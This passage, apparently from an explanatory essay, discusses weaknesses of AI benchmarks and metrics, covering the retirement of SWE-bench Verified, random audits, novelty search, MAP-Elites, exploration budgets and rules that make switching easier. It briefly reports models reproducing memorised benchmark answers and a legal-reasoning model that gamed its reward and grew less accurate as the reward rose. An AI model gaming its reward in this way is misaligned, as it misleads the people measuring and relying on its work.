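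Gans (2026), in *Artificial Jagged Intelligence*, suggests that developers publish results for each category of task, so that customers can apply their own weights. Suppose half of a benchmark consists of letters and the other half of spreadsheets. Model P gets 90% of the letters and 60% of the spreadsheets right, while model Q gets 70% and 76%. P's overall score is 75% and Q's is 73%. But an accountant whose work is 80% spreadsheets would get 66% accuracy from P and about 75% from Q. To choose the right weights, the accountant has to spend time finding out how their work divides between the categories.

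More metrics also cost more to collect and are harder to understand. *Building less-flawed metrics* warns that people who want cheap, clear and timely measures often end up with "expensive, confusing, biased, unreliable, and out-of-date" ones. A manager with twenty metrics can also nearly always find one that has improved.

### Retiring a worn-out benchmark

Even a good test becomes less reliable if developers use it for long enough. New questions can reveal the problem, as the supervised retests did in Chicago's schools, but someone then has to give up the old test.

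In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified, one of the best-known programming benchmarks, and urged other developers to stop too. The benchmark contains 500 real problems from open-source software. Given a description of a fault, a model must change the code so that it passes hidden tests. OpenAI had released the benchmark only 18 months earlier, after three experts had checked each problem.

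According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), engineers re-examined 138 problems that one of the company's models often failed and found serious faults in 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the problem description didn't mention. The faulty problems make up about 16% of the benchmark, so a model that failed all of them and solved everything else would score about 84%. The best published score was already 80.9%, which left hardly any room for real improvement.

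Models had also seen some of the answers. GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could each reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. For one of them, the test required a setting that the description didn't specify, and the model's reasoning shows that it remembered the setting from a later version of the software.

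OpenAI wasn't neutral, because the 80.9% score belonged to its competitor Anthropic, but it published examples of the faults, which anyone can check. The evaluator Epoch AI also labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its results page, *SWE-bench Verified*, although it upgraded its own software for running the benchmark that same month.

Dropping a benchmark interrupts the record of progress unless developers run the old and new tests side by side for a while. The replacement may also have similar faults. OpenAI switched to SWE-bench Pro, where it found less leakage but still some. Privately written questions are less likely to leak, but they are expensive. If an engineer who costs £500 a day needs two days to write and check each problem, 500 problems cost £500,000, and the test may last only 18 months. Keeping the questions private also prevents outsiders from checking them for faults.

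AI developers seem fairly willing to replace their tests. A speaker in Epoch AI's *Are AI benchmarks doomed* recalls that models had suddenly mastered existing benchmarks at least twice before, and that after the first time researchers had to be clever to come up with harder ones. Developers have good reason to replace tests, because they can't compare their best models on a test that all of them pass.

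### Audits without warning

Unseen questions work partly because nobody knows what to prepare for, but the economist Edward Lazear showed in 2006 that this uncertainty can backfire. For example, a teacher should cover ten topics, but the exam covers only two. If the school announces the two topics, the teacher will teach only those. If it keeps them secret, each topic has a 20% chance of coming up. If teaching a topic takes 1 unit of effort and each untaught topic on the exam brings a penalty of 6, the average penalty for skipping a topic is 1.2. That is more than the effort of teaching it, so the teacher covers all ten. But if the penalty is only 4, the average falls to 0.8, and the teacher covers none. The school would then have done better to announce the topics. An unpredictable audit therefore needs either a good chance of happening or a serious penalty.

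There is good evidence that random checks can be part of an effective system. In Gujarat, India, factories chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) ran an experiment in which some factories got a randomly assigned auditor, a central fund paid those auditors, and other inspectors rechecked a random sample of the readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report an illegal reading as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. Because the experiment changed several things at once, we can't tell how much of the improvement came from the random checks.

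AI audits can be much more cooperative. *Operationalising AI governance through ethics-based auditing* (2024) describes one at the drug company AstraZeneca, which was most useful when outside auditors and the company's experts debated how to measure properties of particular models. The paper concludes that metrics in such work serve mainly to prompt ethical discussion and inform design, rather than to decide whether a system is ethical. This approach could well lead to better metrics, but it would be a poor way to detect problems that a company wants to hide.

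### Searching without a goal

Better tests help people choose among the methods they already have. To find new ones, *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) proposes rewarding anything that hasn't happened before, instead of progress towards the goal. It compares the problem to a Chinese finger trap, a woven tube that tightens when you pull your fingers apart. To escape, you first have to push them together, which looks like a step backwards.

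Their main experiment used a simulated robot in a maze, steered by a small neural network that senses nearby walls and the direction of the goal. The usual approach is to try out many networks, score each by how close its robot gets to the goal, and make slightly altered copies of the best. But some dead ends in these mazes lie near the goal, so the pool of candidates tends to fill up with robots stuck in a dead end. The approach discards any robot that sets off on the longer route that leads to the goal.

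Novelty search keeps everything except the score. It records where each robot stops and compares that place with the stopping places of the other current robots and of an archive of earlier ones. The robot's novelty is the average distance to its *k* nearest neighbours:

ρ(x) = (1/k) Σ dist(x, μᵢ)

where x is the robot's stopping place and μᵢ is the *i*th nearest of the others. If the three nearest places are 1, 2 and 3 units away, the novelty is 2. If they are 20, 25 and 30 units away, it is 25. (The maze experiments used squared distances.) Robots above a certain novelty join the archive, so going to the same place again later earns little. The program then makes altered copies of the most novel robots and repeats the process until one of them happens to reach the goal.

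The table shows how many of 40 runs solved each maze.

| What the program rewards | Easier maze | Harder maze |
|---|---|---|
| Closeness to the goal | 40 | 3 |
| Novelty | 40 | 39 |
| Nothing (random choice) | 21 | 4 |

In the easier maze, novelty search needed about 18,000 trials on average, compared with 56,000 for the usual approach of rewarding closeness to the goal. In the harder one, rewarding closeness was no better than choosing at random. *Surprise Search for Evolutionary Divergence* (2017) introduces a later method that rewards robots for departing from what recent generations would lead you to expect. In an even more misleading maze, this method succeeded in 67 of 100 runs, novelty search in 48, and rewarding closeness in none.

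These results are striking, but the mazes favour novelty search. *Exploring Promising Stepping Stones by Combining Novelty Search with Interactive Evolution* (2012) notes that the dead ends are there by design. If a score points in the right direction, ignoring it wastes information. Lehman and Stanley say that novelty search is no panacea and suits problems where the score misleads, where behaviour is easy to describe, and where the surroundings limit what can happen. A maze's walls limit where a robot can stop, but in an open field it could keep finding new stopping places forever by driving further away. The number of possible behaviours also grows very quickly with the number of features that matter, since 20 yes-or-no features give over a million combinations.

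The number of trials required is another obstacle. Novelty search took about 35,000 trials on average when it solved the harder maze. Running that many takes little computation in a simple simulation, but nobody can train 35,000 large language models to see which ones turn out differently.

### Keeping the best of each kind

Later methods brought back the score but used it to compare each design only with similar ones. In MAP-Elites, which Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Jeff Clune introduced in 2015, a researcher divides the possible designs into cells. For a six-legged robot, the researcher might group ways of walking by how much they use each leg. The program alters a stored design, tests the result and keeps it if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the design already there. A slow walk that hardly uses the front left leg can therefore survive even if many walks in other cells are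 faster.

Cully, Clune and colleagues (2015) used this method to store about 13,000 ways for a robot to walk. When they damaged the robot, it tried promising alternatives from the store and in less than two minutes found one that worked. This is unusually direct evidence that having spare alternatives is useful when conditions change. Building the store took about two weeks of computing in advance, most of it spent on walks that the robot would never need.

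Researchers now combine such archives with language models. In Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in 2025, a language model alters programs from an archive that balances quality against variety. The system found a way to multiply 4-by-4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a method from 1969 needs. The number of multiplications is a very narrow metric, so a system can optimise hard for one number without reducing the variety of methods.

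Searching with an archive can still stall on problems that need specialised knowledge. *Self-Evolving Algorithm-Design Agents* proposes also retraining the language model on good programs from the archive. The method removes programs that differ only in their comments or layout, and keeps a close variant of an existing program only if it performs clearly better. After training on four chip-design problems, a model with 8 billion parameters did better on average across 16 such problems than two leading archive-based systems, OpenEvolve and ShinkaEvolve, and came close to the much larger GPT-5.5. But the method changes both the archive and the training, so the result doesn't show how much variety contributed.

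All of these methods require somebody to decide what counts as different. Engineers who sort programs by length, for example, may end up with long and short versions of the same idea. Chen and colleagues' remedy for lost variety is to train hardest on the problems a model rarely solves. This avoids having to define difference, but it can only strengthen approaches the model already tries now and then.

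### A separate budget for exploration

An archive would not have helped the two-method laboratory, because B needed months of funding. Suppose the laboratory reserves every fourth month for whichever method is behind. A then reaches its ceiling of 80 in month 6 instead of month 5, which is a small delay. B reaches 82 and overtakes A in month 28.

The laboratory could do much better by switching as soon as a month of funding brings no improvement. It would notice in month 6 that A had stalled and start on B in month 7, and B would overtake A in month 13. But a real method rarely stops improving all at once. If A kept gaining a tenth of a point a month, this rule would never lead the laboratory to try B, whereas the fixed budget would.

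Reserved budgets are easily diverted to other uses. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then to a new team that would study how to control AI systems much smarter than people. Fortune reported in May 2024, after OpenAI had dissolved the team, that the company had repeatedly turned down the team's requests and had never given it close to that amount. The team was doing safety research rather than looking for better products, but in March's terms the returns were just as distant and uncertain.

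A company can better protect exploration by putting it in a separate unit with its own staff and measures of success. O'Reilly and Tushman (2004), in *The Ambidextrous Organization*, examined 35 attempts to develop breakthrough products or services. More than 90% succeeded when run in separate units that reported to the same senior managers as the main business. Only about a quarter succeeded within the company's ordinary structure, and none did in teams that worked across departments or in teams without management support. However, the sample is small, and companies may set up separate units for the ideas they already believe in most.

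Larger studies find a weaker link. Junni and colleagues (2013) combined earlier studies and found that companies that both explored and exploited tended to perform better, though this depended on the industry and on how researchers measured performance. Uotila and colleagues (2009) found that the financial performance of large American manufacturers rose with the share of exploration in their activities up to a point, and then fell. These studies can't rule out that successful companies have more money for exploration.

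Separation can also cut a unit off from the people who would have to use its results. In 1970, Xerox opened a research centre in California, far from its East Coast headquarters. The centre invented the laser printer, which earned Xerox a great deal of money, and much of the modern personal computer, from which mostly other companies profited. Paying researchers for long-term success, as Manso recommends, wouldn't have solved that problem, because the researchers had already succeeded.

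### Making it cheaper to leave

Lawmakers can reduce the risk of lock-in by setting a date to reconsider a rule. The EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires the European Commission to check every year whether its lists of banned and high-risk uses need to change. The Commission must also report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that. Even if the Commission finds a fault in a rule, the rule stays in force until someone changes it.

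A sunset clause is stronger, because the rule expires unless lawmakers renew it. Texas has applied sunset clauses to its state agencies since 1977, usually with a review every 12 years. It has renewed most agencies and abolished several dozen. Each review takes officials' time, and a company may hesitate to invest in complying with a rule that could soon expire.

A right to leave with their data keeps alternatives open for customers. Under the EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, a cloud provider can demand no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to switch. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if 30 days isn't technically feasible. From January 2027 it can't charge for switching. In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget instructed federal agencies in April 2025 to guard against dependence on one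 supplier when they buy AI, for instance by asking for portable data and models.

Paying for portability is a kind of insurance. Take the company whose old billing system would cost £150,000 to replace with one that saved £100,000 over five years. Suppose it could have paid £10,000 at the start for a contract that guaranteed usable exports, which would have cut the cost of switching to £60,000. If a better system appeared, the company would switch and gain £40,000, whereas without the contract it wouldn't switch. The contract is therefore worth buying if the chance of a better system appearing is more than one in four.

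Something adopted only as a trial is easier still to abandon. German law lets makers of medical apps collect money from public health insurers for 12 months while they gather evidence that their app helps patients. The regulator can extend this by up to 12 more months. If the evidence doesn't arrive, it removes the app from the list of those insurers cover, as it has done several times. This works because the law sets the deadline and the condition before patients and doctors come to depend on an app. The drawback is that insurers have paid for some apps that never proved a benefit, and makers could set their own prices for the first year.

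### Acemoglu's simpler metrics and narrower systems

Acemoglu wants developers to use simpler metrics that are harder to game, and to confine systems to clearly defined domains such as legal work. Ideally, each domain would have its own model, but he considers it more realistic to build specialised applications that use only some of a general model's abilities. He compares today's leading models to cars with impressive engines but faulty steering and brakes, and argues that people shouldn't rely on them until they are roadworthy.

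One metric can more easily capture most of the goal in a narrow domain, so using simpler metrics there need not conflict with the advice to use many. For example, AlphaFold is Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its developers could test it on proteins whose shapes laboratories had measured but not yet published, which is very hard to game. Its success earned two of them a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry.

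Few domains have such a clear test, and confining AI to particular domains doesn't remove the need for one. The legal-reasoning model worked in the kind of domain Acemoglu has in mind, but its reward was easy to game, and it became less accurate as the reward rose.

The main objection to separate models is that general training has produced the largest gains. Nori and colleagues (2023) found that GPT-4, a general model, correctly answered 90.2% of a set of American medical exam questions when given carefully designed prompts. Med-PaLM 2, which Google had trained further on medicine, had scored 86.5%. A developer that had built only a separate model for each domain might well have missed this gain. The objection applies much less to specialised applications, because a law firm's application can use a general model and still be limited to legal work.

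Gans raises a different objection, which also applies to restrictions on use. He argues that keeping AI within safe domains would discourage experiments and leave them to a few people, and that most of today's uses would never have appeared under such limits. He would rather let people try things and deal with the problems afterwards, much as societies already manage flawed people.

The argument for experimenting first and correcting later is strong where mistakes are easy to reverse. A shop that tries a chatbot and dislikes it can cancel at the end of the month. The argument is weaker for a hospital that would need a year to replace its AI system, or for harm that nobody can undo. The approach therefore works best when customers can take their data with them and trials have an end date, and somebody has to arrange both before the experiment starts.
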